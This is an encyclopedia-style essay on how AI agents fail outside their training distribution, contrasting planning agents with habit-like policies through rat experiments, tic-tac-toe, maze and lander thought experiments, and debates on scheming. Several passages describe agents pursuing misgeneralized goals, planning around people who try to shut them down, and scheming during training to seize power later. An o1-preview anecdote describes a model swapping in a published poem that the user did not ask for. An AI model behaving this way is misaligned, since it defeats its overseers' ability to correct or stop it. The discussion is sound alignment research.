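# Competent and incompetent failure outside the training distribution: planning agents and habit-like policies

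## Habits, plans and the two ways to fail in an unfamiliar situation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game player, a robot controller or a language model that operates a computer. Developers train an agent on a limited range of situations and then use it in a wider range. In a situation unlike its training, the agent may lose its skills, which is called incompetent failure or capability failure. Or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal that nobody intended, which is called competent failure.

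Safety researchers worry mostly about competent failure, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal skilfully can do more damage than one that acts ineptly. They disagree about which agents are prone to it. One argument is that planning agents are, because an agent that works out the consequences of its actions will keep its skill in new surroundings, while one that relies on learned reactions will mostly break down. The distinction between planning and reacting predates modern AI and comes largely from experiments on rats.

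### Policies, rewards and world models

An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions. The rule can be a simple table with one entry for each situation, or it can involve a long calculation. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Because a good action may lead to reward only much later, many methods also learn values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow from a situation or from an action taken in it.

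An agent's training distribution is the set of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each. Situations that differ from these are out of distribution, even if the difference looks slight to a human, such as a change in the colour of a maze's doors.

Some agents also have a world model, a part that predicts which situation will follow from an action and how much reward that situation will bring. Model-based reinforcement learning uses this model to plan, comparing the predicted results of different courses of action before taking any of them. Model-free reinforcement learning doesn't use a world model and relies on what worked before.

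These labels describe how a policy is learned, not how the finished policy works. A planning agent predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that best serve a goal. A habit-like policy responds to a situation with learned reactions, without predicting the results of its actions. Model-free training usually suggests habits but does not guarantee them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a neural network could come to run a planning algorithm if planning helped it to score well in training. In their view, whether it does so depends on its internal workings, and behaviour alone does not settle the question. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably without searching for ways to do it. The same difficulty arises with a language model's in-context reasoning,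 the text it writes to itself before it answers or acts, because that text can look like a plan without guiding what the model does.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Psychologists had faced this problem in animals. They call behaviour a habit when a familiar stimulus triggers it more or less automatically. Goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action leads to and wanting that result. The two can look identical. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. To find out which, an experimenter has to make the food worthless to the rat without letting it learn anything new about the lever.

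In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, sucrose pellets, and also gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the experimental group came to dislike the food it had worked for and the control group came to dislike the free food. Finally, they gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything, so no rat could learn during the test that a press led to a food it now disliked.

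The rats that had turned against their earned food pressed less than the controls, even though no rat had ever pressed the lever and then fallen ill from the result. The usual explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Not every psychologist accepts this cognitive account, but the control group rules out the possibility that illness alone reduced the pressing. All the rats had been ill, and later tests confirmed that the aversions in the two groups were about equally strong.

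Adams then varied the amount of training in a 1982 experiment. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and another made 500. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect on the second; if anything, those rats pressed more vigorously for a food they had come to dislike. The extra training had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

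Extensive training does not always produce a habit. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reports one exception, and *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) collects others. Heavily trained rats stay sensitive to devaluation when they have two different actions that earn two different foods. The last action before the reward, putting the head into the food tray, also seems to resist becoming a habit, though the evidence for this is thinner. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, whereas rats with lesions in part of the prefrontal cortex lose that sensitivity even after moderate training. So a rat appears to have both kinds of control, and one can take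 over from the other.

### What the theory of learning made of habits

Reinforcement-learning theorists matched the habits in these results with model-free learning and the goal-directed actions with model-based learning, a comparison that now appears in textbooks. Daw and colleagues describe the model-free method as caching, in which the agent stores one number for each action that summarises how much reward the action eventually brings, but not what the reward is. A cached value for "press the lever" therefore cannot change just because pellets have become disgusting. The model-based method is a tree search, which makes a new prediction each time by chaining together the expected result of each step.

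A small maze shows what this means in practice. A left turn at the entrance leads to a fork with boxes worth 0 and 4. A right turn leads to a fork with boxes worth 2 and 3. A common caching rule updates the stored value Q of taking action *a* in situation *s* after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, the "max" term is the best stored value in the next situation, and α sets how fast the agent learns. After long practice the agent stores a value of 4 for turning left at the entrance and 3 for turning right, so it goes left and collects a reward of 4.

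Now suppose the reward in the best box drops from 4 to 1, and α is one half. On the next run the agent goes left as usual. The smaller reward lowers the stored value of the final turn from 4 to 2.5, but the value of the left turn at the entrance stays at 4, because the agent updated it before reaching the box. A second run lowers the entrance value to 3.25, still above the value of 3 for turning right. A third lowers it to 2.5, so the agent turns right on the fourth run. A planning agent can adjust without these runs. If it is placed in the reduced box once, without running through the maze, it can update its world model with the new reward. The next time it plans, it compares rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and goes to the box worth 3.

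Planning also has drawbacks, because a deep search takes time and memory, and shortcuts introduce errors that build up with every step. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimates are and follows the more certain one. In their simulations, tree search was more reliable early on, because a single experience immediately changes the estimates for every action that leads to it. With long practice, the cache became more reliable for the lever press, which is a step further from the food, but not for the visit to the food tray. The simulations reproduced this pattern, also seen in the rats, through a trade-off between accuracy and effort, without assuming that habits are a defect; in a familiar environment, habits work well and take little effort.

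### Tic-tac-toe with the rules reversed

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew much the same contrast without animals in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He describes two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The other reads the rules and runs minimax, a search that follows every move and reply to the end of the game and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If the table holds the moves that minimax would choose, no opponent can tell the programs apart until somebody reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses.

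Take this position, with X to move and the empty squares numbered:

| | | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | O | X |
| O | O | 6 |
| X | X | 9 |

Only three moves are possible, so it is easy to follow the search to the end.

| X plays | Old rules: three in a row wins | New rules: three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X loses: O takes 6 and completes the middle row | Draw: O must avoid 6 and takes 9, and X fills 6 without completing a row |
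| 6 | Draw: O has to block at 9, and X fills 1 | X loses: O takes 1, which leaves X only square 9 |
| 9 | X wins at once | X loses at once |

Under the old rules both programs play 9, and nothing in the earlier games could have revealed the difference between them. After the change, the table still lists 9 for this position, and the program that follows it loses immediately. The minimax program searches again under the new rules, finds that two of its moves lose, and plays 1 for a draw.

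For Shah, the purpose of saying that an agent pursues a goal is to predict that, in new circumstances, it will do whatever best achieves that goal. This prediction works for the minimax program but fails for the table. Shah does not define goal pursuit as search, though, because a program could search its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, and hardly anyone would call that a goal. Humans also often pursue goals without having an explicit scoring rule in the brain.

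A 2020 forum post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, compared Shah's two players with the textbook comparison with habits and found the fit good but imperfect, because an animal at least learns its habits, while a programmer can fill a table with anything. Shah replied that the distinction is blurred for AI systems too. Several model-free systems seem fairly goal-directed, including OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. So does a program that solves simple mazes by keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, though it is hard to find a world model in it. Shah sees a continuous spectrum from habit to goal-directed thought, so "planning agent" and "habit-like policy" are best taken as names for its two ends.

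Search can make a program competent in a new situation, but it doesn't make the program's goal correct. The minimax program in the tic-tac-toe example does well because it receives the new rules, and with them the right goal. If it kept its search but still scored three in a row as a win, it would play 9 in the position above and lose, just like the table. On a larger board the two would behave differently. The table has no entries for that board, so the program using it would be stuck, while the searching program would look for the surest way to get three in a row, which loses the game under the new rules.

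### Two kinds of robustness

Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working out of distribution, and they usually express robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance when conditions change. Vladimir Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) argues for splitting it into two axes. One measures whether an agent's capabilities survive the change. The other, which Mikulik calls alignment, measures whether its goal still matches the goal of its training.

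An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why one number can't adequately describe how an agent performs outside its training distribution. Developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red, then test it in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to the blue doors, in which case its capabilities and goal have both carried over. It may bump around and get nowhere. Or it may navigate efficiently to the red objects, because "reach something red" earned full reward in training just as "reach a door" did. The last two agents both score zero on doors reached, but they are far apart on Mikulik's two axes because only the one that goes to red objects has kept its capabilities.

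Langosco, Koch and colleagues later produced both failures in a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they distorted the contrast of the image, they got a capability failure. When they moved the coin away from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent ran past it and skilfully finished the level. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization, which means competent failure when the feedback in training was correct.

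Mikulik's picture implies that more robustness is not always better. Suppose one of the red objects in the maze is a furnace. An agent that gets lost may occasionally stumble into it, but one that has learned to seek red and can navigate any maze will reach it every time, and sooner as its navigation improves. Better navigation helps only if the intended goal has carried over. Mikulik concludes that for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be better than competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The worry grows with ability, because a sufficiently capable agent whose skills extend to dealing with people might hinder an attempt to shut it down.

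Mikulik maps the two failures onto a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a novel situation. In a malign failure, it continues to behave competently but in pursuit of an unintended goal. Christiano allows that the erratic behaviour of a benign failure can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, and that an attacker can exploit it. Unlike benign failures, malign ones push consistently towards whatever the system happens to pursue, at the expense of what people value. Christiano also concedes that the distinction is not always clear. If a system guesses slightly wrong about what people want and then searches hard for the best way to provide it, it ends up working against them.

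Mikulik admits that the two axes are hard to measure. One reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested inferring which reward an agent seems to pursue from its behaviour in the new situation, then measuring how much training a fresh agent needs to do equally well by that reward. The more training it needs, the more capability the original agent kept. But the inference is unreliable, because an observer can describe any blunder as the perfect pursuit of some odd goal. Another reader asked whether pure capability failures exist at all. The best answer in the exchange was an example from robotics. Some robots plan by searching for movements that score well on a hand-written reward. In a new environment the search often proves too hard, and the robot does badly by that same reward. The goal is written in the program and has not changed, so only the capability can have failed. The example also counts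 against simply equating planning with competence, because these robots plan and still fail.

Researchers mostly agree that the two failures differ, but agree much less on which agents are prone to which. One view is that planning agents fail more dangerously, because search keeps them effective in new surroundings whether or not their goal is right, while habit-like policies mostly stop acting competently. Matthew Barnett argues in *malign generalization without internal search* (2020) that competent failure doesn't require planning, since a set of fixed reactions tied to the wrong cue can steer an agent skilfully to the wrong place. A third view is that capable agents fail mostly through inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues found in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between repeated attempts rather than from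 a consistent mistake, rises the longer models reason and act. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

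## The case that planning agents fail more dangerously

The argument against planning agents has five steps, which come from several writers:

1. Training leaves the goal underdetermined. Many goals earn full reward in the training situations and lead to different behaviour only outside them.
2. A planning agent recomputes its actions in each new situation, using its world model and its goal.
3. Its skill therefore survives the change of situation, even if its goal is one that nobody intended.
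4. Whatever stands between the agent and its goal becomes something to plan around. This can include people who try to stop it.
5. A habit-like policy has no learned response to a truly new situation, so it falls back on something familiar or breaks down. Either way, it does not push steadily towards a bad result.

The reasoning about planners comes largely from Hubinger and colleagues. They point out that an agent's actions no longer depend on the reward once training is over. If the agent plans, its actions depend on whatever goal it plans with, so in unfamiliar surroundings its behaviour should serve that goal more reliably than the goal of training. They compare this with evolution. Plants run on heuristics selected by evolution, but humans also plan, and so can do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Humans can also decide not to have children,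 which is a failure when judged by reproductive success. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. They also concede in a footnote that they assume search gives an agent a coherent goal, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

Which obstacles an agent plans around depends on what its world model covers. If someone shuts a gate in a maze, an agent that plans its route will look for another way round. A person reaching for the off switch is also an obstacle, but only if the agent can predict that the person will switch it off and that its goal will then go unmet. A chess program never plans around its operator, because its world model contains only the board. The bleakest forecast for agents with broader models is in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, where a researcher who works on aligning model-based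 reinforcement learners predicts that one proposed way of training powerful agents would produce an AI that cooperates only while doing so is in its own interest. This forecast is based on theory, and nobody has yet built the agents it describes.

Matthew Barnett disputes the claim about habits using the example of a "switch-case" agent, which selects among fixed routines. Even if the claim is true, the argument is open to challenge, first on how likely the goal is to be wrong.

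### How likely is a wrong goal?

A wrong goal does not become likely just because many goals fit the training, as Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are responding to the fear that AIs will become schemers, which behave well in training in order to pursue hidden aims later. Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report on scheming that a much wider range of goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely, and that this was a reason to take scheming seriously.

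Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gives the wrong sum for most other pairs, so counting alone would lead us to expect the network to fail on new pairs. In experiments, networks trained this way do generalise to new pairs.

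The parody works against bare counting, but less well against the argument about planners. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a schemer does not violate the pattern, because it pursues the same goal during and after training. The same is true of the maze agent that seeks red objects instead of doors. That neural networks succeed on new inputs is therefore good evidence that skill can carry over to new situations, but much weaker evidence about which goal that skill will serve.

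Belrose and Pope also doubt that an agent has a precise inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so its evolutionary history is consistent with both "catch flies" and "catch black dots" as its goal. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no such exact goal, and that talk of goals is only a way of summarising behaviour. On their view, evolution and AI training need only produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter.

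People then disagree about which situations those are. One commenter cited birth rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China as evidence that evolution's training has carried over badly. The reply was that the modern world is not a relevant scenario for evolution. That may be fair to evolution, but developers' agents could also end up in a world that their training did not cover. A defender of the essay thought this unlikely, because the shift from training to use is mild and developers keep training their systems on new data from use. An opponent gave the example of a tank detector trained on photographs in which all the tanks appear in daylight and all the scenes without tanks are at night. The detector could simply learn to detect daylight, and one could worry about this without believing that it was scheming. The opponent expected far larger shifts once AI agents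 run research projects on their own and come across real opportunities to seize power.

### How far search moves an agent from its habits

In another exchange under the essay, a commenter rejected a common argument that reinforcement learning is not very dangerous because it generalises cautiously. According to that argument, an agent outside its training distribution will not suddenly carry out multi-step plans it never saw in training, and will probably fall back on familiar, safe behaviour. The commenter objected that this treats model-free learning as the central case and planning as a small correction.

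One commenter denied that planning would move an agent arbitrarily far from its starting policy, because search uses computing power and an agent will search only as much as it needs to perform well. Another accepted that search is limited in this way but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that an agent will keep searching as long as the benefits justify the computing power, and that an agent with more computing power can search more and so depart further from its default reactions.

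They were arguing about Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go. The search builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, estimates how good it is, and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move that led there. The original method makes this estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game and seeing who wins. AlphaZero uses a neural network's estimate instead, so some people object to calling its search "Monte Carlo".

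At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the move so far. P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search, so it represents habit. N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, n(a) is the number of those that chose this move, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Each new visit to a move increases n(a), which weakens the influence of habit on the move's score. After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

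Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, although B is better. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.5, and every one through B returns 0.9. Let *c* be 1, let untried moves have a value of 0, and let the first simulation follow the habit. The first 41 simulations all choose A. The 42nd tries B, and the search then keeps choosing B until well past the 300th simulation. If the program stops after 50 simulations, A has 41 visits and B has 9, so it plays A. If it stops after 100, B leads by 59 to 41, so it plays B instead of following the habit.

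AlphaZero also turns such departures into new habits. Its network begins with random settings and plays badly. Training then adjusts it to predict each game's winner and to favour the moves that the search visited most. The next search starts from this better network and improves on it again. The commenter who expected agents to keep searching gave AlphaZero as an example of how this process can lead from random moves to superhuman play.

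This kind of improvement provably works for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from following a policy starting in situation *s*, and let Q(s, a) be the expected total if the agent takes action *a* first and then follows the policy. If a new policy always chooses an action for which Q(s, a) is at least V(s), it will do at least as well as the old policy from every situation. An agent that keeps choosing the action with the highest Q, and recalculates the values after each round, eventually reaches an optimal policy, whichever policy it started with.

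The proof measures improvement by the agent's total reward. If that reward differs from what people want, further rounds can make the agent better at the wrong thing. The proof also assumes that the agent has a correct model of what its actions will lead to, which is much easier to provide in chess than outside it.

Belrose and Pope have a stronger case when the search can only choose among plans that something else has written. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a second program to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that increasing N would lead the system to plans that exploit quirks of the second program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not make the system blackmail the hospital into cancelling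 surgery. The search explicitly minimises a score, but the plans it finds are not a flexible effort to prevent lawsuits.

Such a system stays fairly close to familiar plans because generating N plans makes any particular plan at most N times more likely to appear. For example, a plan that the language model writes with a probability of one in a billion has at most a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among 1,000. Search over individual steps can move much further from familiar plans. If a plan has ten steps and the system chooses the best of ten suggestions at each, it can make a particular plan up to ten billion times more likely with only 100 suggestions. This requires a score that can judge single steps, which a good world model helps to provide.

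Developers can also use a penalty to keep an agent close to its starting behaviour. In reinforcement learning for language models, they often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from a base policy. If the new policy always takes an action to which the base policy gave probability *x*, the divergence for that choice is log(1/*x*). Belrose and Pope compare such training to Bayesian inference, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

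*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a 2025 paper, shows that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. The penalty can be weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs restraint. In a familiar situation, the predictor might assign a probability of one in a billion to an action that a trusted person would never take, which makes the divergence about 21. In an unfamiliar situation, its predictions may be less certain. It might then assign the same action a probability of one in a hundred, and the divergence drops to less than 5.

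After OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, a commenter reported what looked like a sudden switch similar to the one in the example with moves A and B. The commenter had asked for a six-line rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word begins with "s", a task from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. After several revisions, the only remaining error was a stray "the". Asked to revise again, the model dropped its own poem and produced the published translation of Lem's, which met every condition but wasn't the original poem the commenter had wanted. The commenter attributed the switch to about 140 seconds of search across the attempts, but that is only a guess about how the model works. Another participant got a poem in which every word began with "s" from GPT-4o, a model without such reasoning.

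Search and habit can also improve each other. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* distinguishes direct optimisation, in which a system searches for a good action when it needs one, from amortised optimisation, in which a network learns from the results of earlier optimisation. AlphaZero does both. The commenter expects future AI to develop in this direction and thinks most of the danger lies there rather than in simply scaling up generative models. This complicates the contrast between planners and habit-like policies, because a network can keep what a search discovered even after developers remove the search.

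### The trade-off in numbers

None of these writers says how likely or harmful each failure would have to be for planning agents to be worse overall. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's goal is wrong in the new situation and *q* the chance that its skill survives. Let Lc be the loss from a competent failure and Li the loss from an incompetent one. The agent loses its skill with probability 1 − q, which costs Li. It keeps its skill but has the wrong goal with probability p·q, which costs Lc. If it keeps both its skill and the right goal, there is no loss. This gives:

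expected loss = p·q·Lc + (1 − q)·Li

Increasing *q* makes competent failure more likely and incompetent failure less likely. Each unit of *q* adds p·Lc to the expected loss and removes Li, so more skill raises the expected loss only when p·Lc is greater than Li.

Suppose the probability of a wrong goal, p, is 20% and the loss from a competent failure, Lc, is 10, so p·Lc is 2. Suppose also that the habit-like policy keeps its skill 10% of the time and the planning agent keeps its skill 80% of the time.

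| Loss from incompetent failure | Habit-like policy (q = 0.1) | Planning agent (q = 0.8) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Li = 1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 |
| Li = 5 | 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7 | 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6 |

The planner is more dangerous when incompetent failure does little harm. When incompetent failure does half as much harm as competent failure, the habit-like policy is more dangerous, even though the planner is still eight times as likely to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. The two are equally dangerous when Li is 2. So someone can accept all of the argument's claims about search and still prefer the planner for a job in which incompetent failure does a lot of harm.

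The model may understate the danger from planners because it treats Lc as fixed. An agent that can plan around attempts to stop it may cause far more damage than one that merely follows a bad route. If Lc rises to 100 in the second row, p·Lc becomes 20 and the planner's expected loss is 17, against 6.5 for the habit. The model also assumes that both agents are equally likely to have a wrong goal. If training is more likely to give planners a wrong goal, this assumption also understates their expected loss. But planners could instead be less likely to have one, especially if their developers can inspect the goal they plan with.

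### When planners lose their skill

The argument holds only if planning keeps an agent competent, but a planner's predictions can also fail in a new situation. A world model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will predict all 20 steps of a plan correctly only about 36% of the time. Search can make matters worse because it selects the plans that look best, and some of them look good only because the model is wrong about them. Many planning agents limit the damage by taking one step, observing the result and planning again. This corrects mistakes about where the agent is, but not a lasting mistake about how the world works.

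These difficulties have given model-based reinforcement learning a poor reputation in practice. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to reconcile that reputation with the method's better theoretical properties. It also examines the training objective associated with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model. The paper constructs cases where this objective fails in environments that involve chance, and others where it needs an exponentially large amount of data even without chance. These counterexamples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

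Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a failure that is more specific to planners. Some agents plan by imagining a future state and then trying to reach it. They can imagine targets that are impossible, or that they cannot reach from where they are now. For example, an agent that has crossed a one-way bridge might still aim for a place on the side it left. Zhao found that most such agents accept their imagined targets without checking them, and calls the often erratic result delusional planning.

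Chasing an impossible target is a failure of capability, because it doesn't help the agent achieve even its own goal. It looks rather like competent failure because nobody wanted the agent to chase that target. To fix this, Zhao trains a separate evaluator that estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects the ones it can't. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

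The same thesis also supports the claim that planning helps skill survive. Zhao gave agents a way to focus their planning on the parts of a situation relevant to their task, and this significantly improved their performance on tasks outside their training. So planning can raise *q*, but how much depends on the quality of the world model and on how the agent handles bad predictions. If a faulty world model lowered the planner's *q* from 0.8 to 0.3 in the first row of the table, its expected loss would fall from 1.8 to 1.3, because the planner would be less able to pursue a wrong goal. In the second row, the same fault would raise the loss from 2.6 to 4.1. Zhao's evaluator raises *q* without checking whether the goal is right, so whether it makes the agent safer depends on *p* and on the two losses.

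### When the planner has the right goal

The case for planning is much stronger if the goal is right. When *p* is zero, the model has no competent failure, and with Li at 5 the planner's expected loss is 1, compared with 4.5 for the habit-like policy. The tic-tac-toe program that read the reversed rules had the same kind of advantage over the lookup table.

The model also understates the value of planning by counting only losses. Suppose an agent that keeps both its skill and the right goal produces a benefit of 2. In the first row of the table, subtracting the expected benefit lowers the habit's figure from 1.1 to 0.94 and the planner's from 1.8 to 0.52. The planner is now the better choice, even though incompetent failure does little harm and the planner still has a 20% chance of having the wrong goal. An advocate of habits could reply that no ordinary benefit makes up for a catastrophe,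 and a large enough Lc does make the habit the better choice again.

Correcting the goal also helps a planner more than a habit-like policy. With Lc at 10, lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the planner's expected loss by 0.8 but the habit-like policy's by only 0.1, because the habit-like policy rarely stays competent enough for its goal to matter. Developers who use planning agents therefore have more to gain from finding out what those agents are pursuing before the agents face unfamiliar situations.

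## The case that competent failure does not need planning

The argument against planners assumes that a habit-like policy has no useful response to a truly new situation, so it flounders. But a situation can be new in the way that matters to people and still look familiar to the agent. Its old reactions then work well and take it somewhere nobody wanted it to go. Matthew Barnett's 2020 essay makes this case with an agent that never plans. The "switch-case" agent takes its name from a programming construct that chooses between blocks of code, and it runs roughly like this:

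```
repeat:
    situation = classify(observation)
    if situation is 1: run routine 1
    if situation is 2: run routine 2
    ...
```

The agent decides what kind of situation it is in and runs the routine stored for that kind, without comparing possible actions or scoring their results.

### The lander that follows red ground

Barnett's main example is a thought experiment based on lunar lander, a simple game that researchers use to train reinforcement-learning agents. The agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. A patch of ground counts as the pad if it lies between two flags, but in training the pad is also always red. An agent that steers towards red therefore earns full reward, and training could leave it with three rules:

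| What the agent observes | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red ground to the left | 45% | 50% |
| Red ground to the right | 50% | 45% |
| Red ground directly below | 35% | 35% |

Now suppose that the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red. If the craft starts directly above the pad, with the crater to its right, it only needs to go down. Instead, the agent follows the rule for red ground on the right and moves right until it is above the crater, then lands there as smoothly as it landed in training. It can do this without any prediction, even in a gust of wind, because it checks where the red ground is on every pass through the loop and corrects its course.

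Barnett admits that a craft sitting undamaged in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggests imagining a lunar vehicle that drives into the crater instead of staying put, confused, and waiting for instructions.

Barnett points out that the agent located the red ground perfectly well, and that we could just as easily say it has a goal that conflicts with ours as say it mistook the crater for a pad. We might expect an agent to correct a simple false belief as it learned more about the world, but Barnett sees no reason to expect that here.

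The example is invented, but anyone could write such a program, and that is enough to refute the claim that competent failure requires planning. This competence is fragile, though, because the lander stays competent only where heading straight for red ground is a good way to reach it. If no red ground is in view, none of the three rules applies and the craft will probably crash, which is an incompetent failure. If a ridge stands between the craft and the crater, the rules may steer it into the ridge, while a planner with a decent world model would fly over.

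### A simple loop with planners inside

The routines in the loop can be as powerful as you like, which answers an objection Barnett expected, that only toy agents work this way. One routine might prove theorems and another might compute the fastest route to Paris. Some could run their own searches, so the agent need not be less capable than one built around a single search.

Barnett's stronger claim is that even in an agent that searches, a competent failure need not come from a search with the wrong objective. For example, a delivery agent might call a route planner for whichever address is printed in red, because in training that was always the customer's address. If the sender's address is printed in red one day, the planner will find an excellent route to the wrong house. The search works correctly, and the fault is in the rule that selects the address.

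Evan Hubinger replied that Barnett had described ordinary optimisation, with a switch statement that selects the objective. On this view, the agent has a piecewise objective, so it pursues one thing in one case and something else in another. Hubinger finds such objectives quite natural.

Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say that this person maximises the probability of being a doctor if the coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, but that only repeats the instruction. We could also say that a calculator maximises the probability of displaying whatever its source code makes it display. An objective with enough special cases can fit any agent, but then it explains no more than a list of rules would.

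This disagreement affects how developers should inspect an agent. A tool that looks for a search objective would find nothing in the lander, and in the delivery agent it would find a route planner working perfectly. Hubinger was less worried, since a fixed switch statement is fairly easy to read once someone has found it. Hubinger saw a harder case in an agent whose own optimisation repeatedly changes its objective, which seems to be how humans work.

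In the other reply, Hubinger accepted that simple agents can keep their skills while pursuing the wrong thing, but thought that skills robust enough to pose a serious risk still need optimisation. Hubinger was "pretty uncertain about that", but Barnett's larger agent doesn't refute it, because some of the agent's routines search. Without those routines, it would be a lander with more rules. Barnett's examples show that an agent can fail competently without search and that a powerful agent can go wrong outside its searches, but not that an agent could become powerful without any search.

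### Would heuristics have been enough for evolution?

One commenter on Barnett's essay objected that humans evolved to search over actions, when evolution could have produced bundles of heuristics instead if they had worked equally well in our ancestors' complex environments. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that Barnett allowed the heuristics to use search, but it still applies to agents that never search.

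Evolution may be a poor guide to neural networks, though. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, argues that evolution favours compact programs because whatever it passes on must fit in a genome. Search is compact, since a program can store a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training would also favour search because it is compact. But a compact program can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program there is, and it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

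Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network in training, works under different limits. The network has plenty of room to store reactions but can do only a fixed amount of computation before it acts. Any computation it uses to compare options is unavailable for making a better first guess. According to the post, training should therefore produce search mainly where there are few shortcuts, as in randomly generated mazes.

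A critic replied that no bundle of heuristics could build a steam engine without a long process of evolutionary trial and error. The post's author gave more credit to culture, which lets humans accumulate knowledge through language and imitation. The author also cited AlphaStar as a program that is superhuman in a complex game and very likely doesn't compare many possibilities before acting. The two partly meant different things by "search". The critic thought that AlphaZero's network searches even without its tree search. The author expected it doesn't, but suspected it might fail in ways similar to a system that does, because it learned to imitate the results of a search.

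Barnett also doubts that humans search very much, and suggested in an earlier discussion that the brain usually weighs three or four options at most, so that its decisions depend mostly on the heuristics that propose them. Another participant replied that a little planning may be enough to make an agent dangerous. Suppose a prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. A prisoner who would walk out of an open door but never looks for one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five layers open. A second prisoner behaves the same way for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour trying to make all five layers fail at once.

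### How far reactions can carry an agent

Chess gives some idea of how much skill carries over to unfamiliar positions without search. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a network of 9 million parameters that chooses moves without searching. On Lichess, an online chess site, the network reached a rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz chess but only 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the comparison is rough. If both ratings were for the same game, the weaker player would score about 5% of the points against the stronger one.

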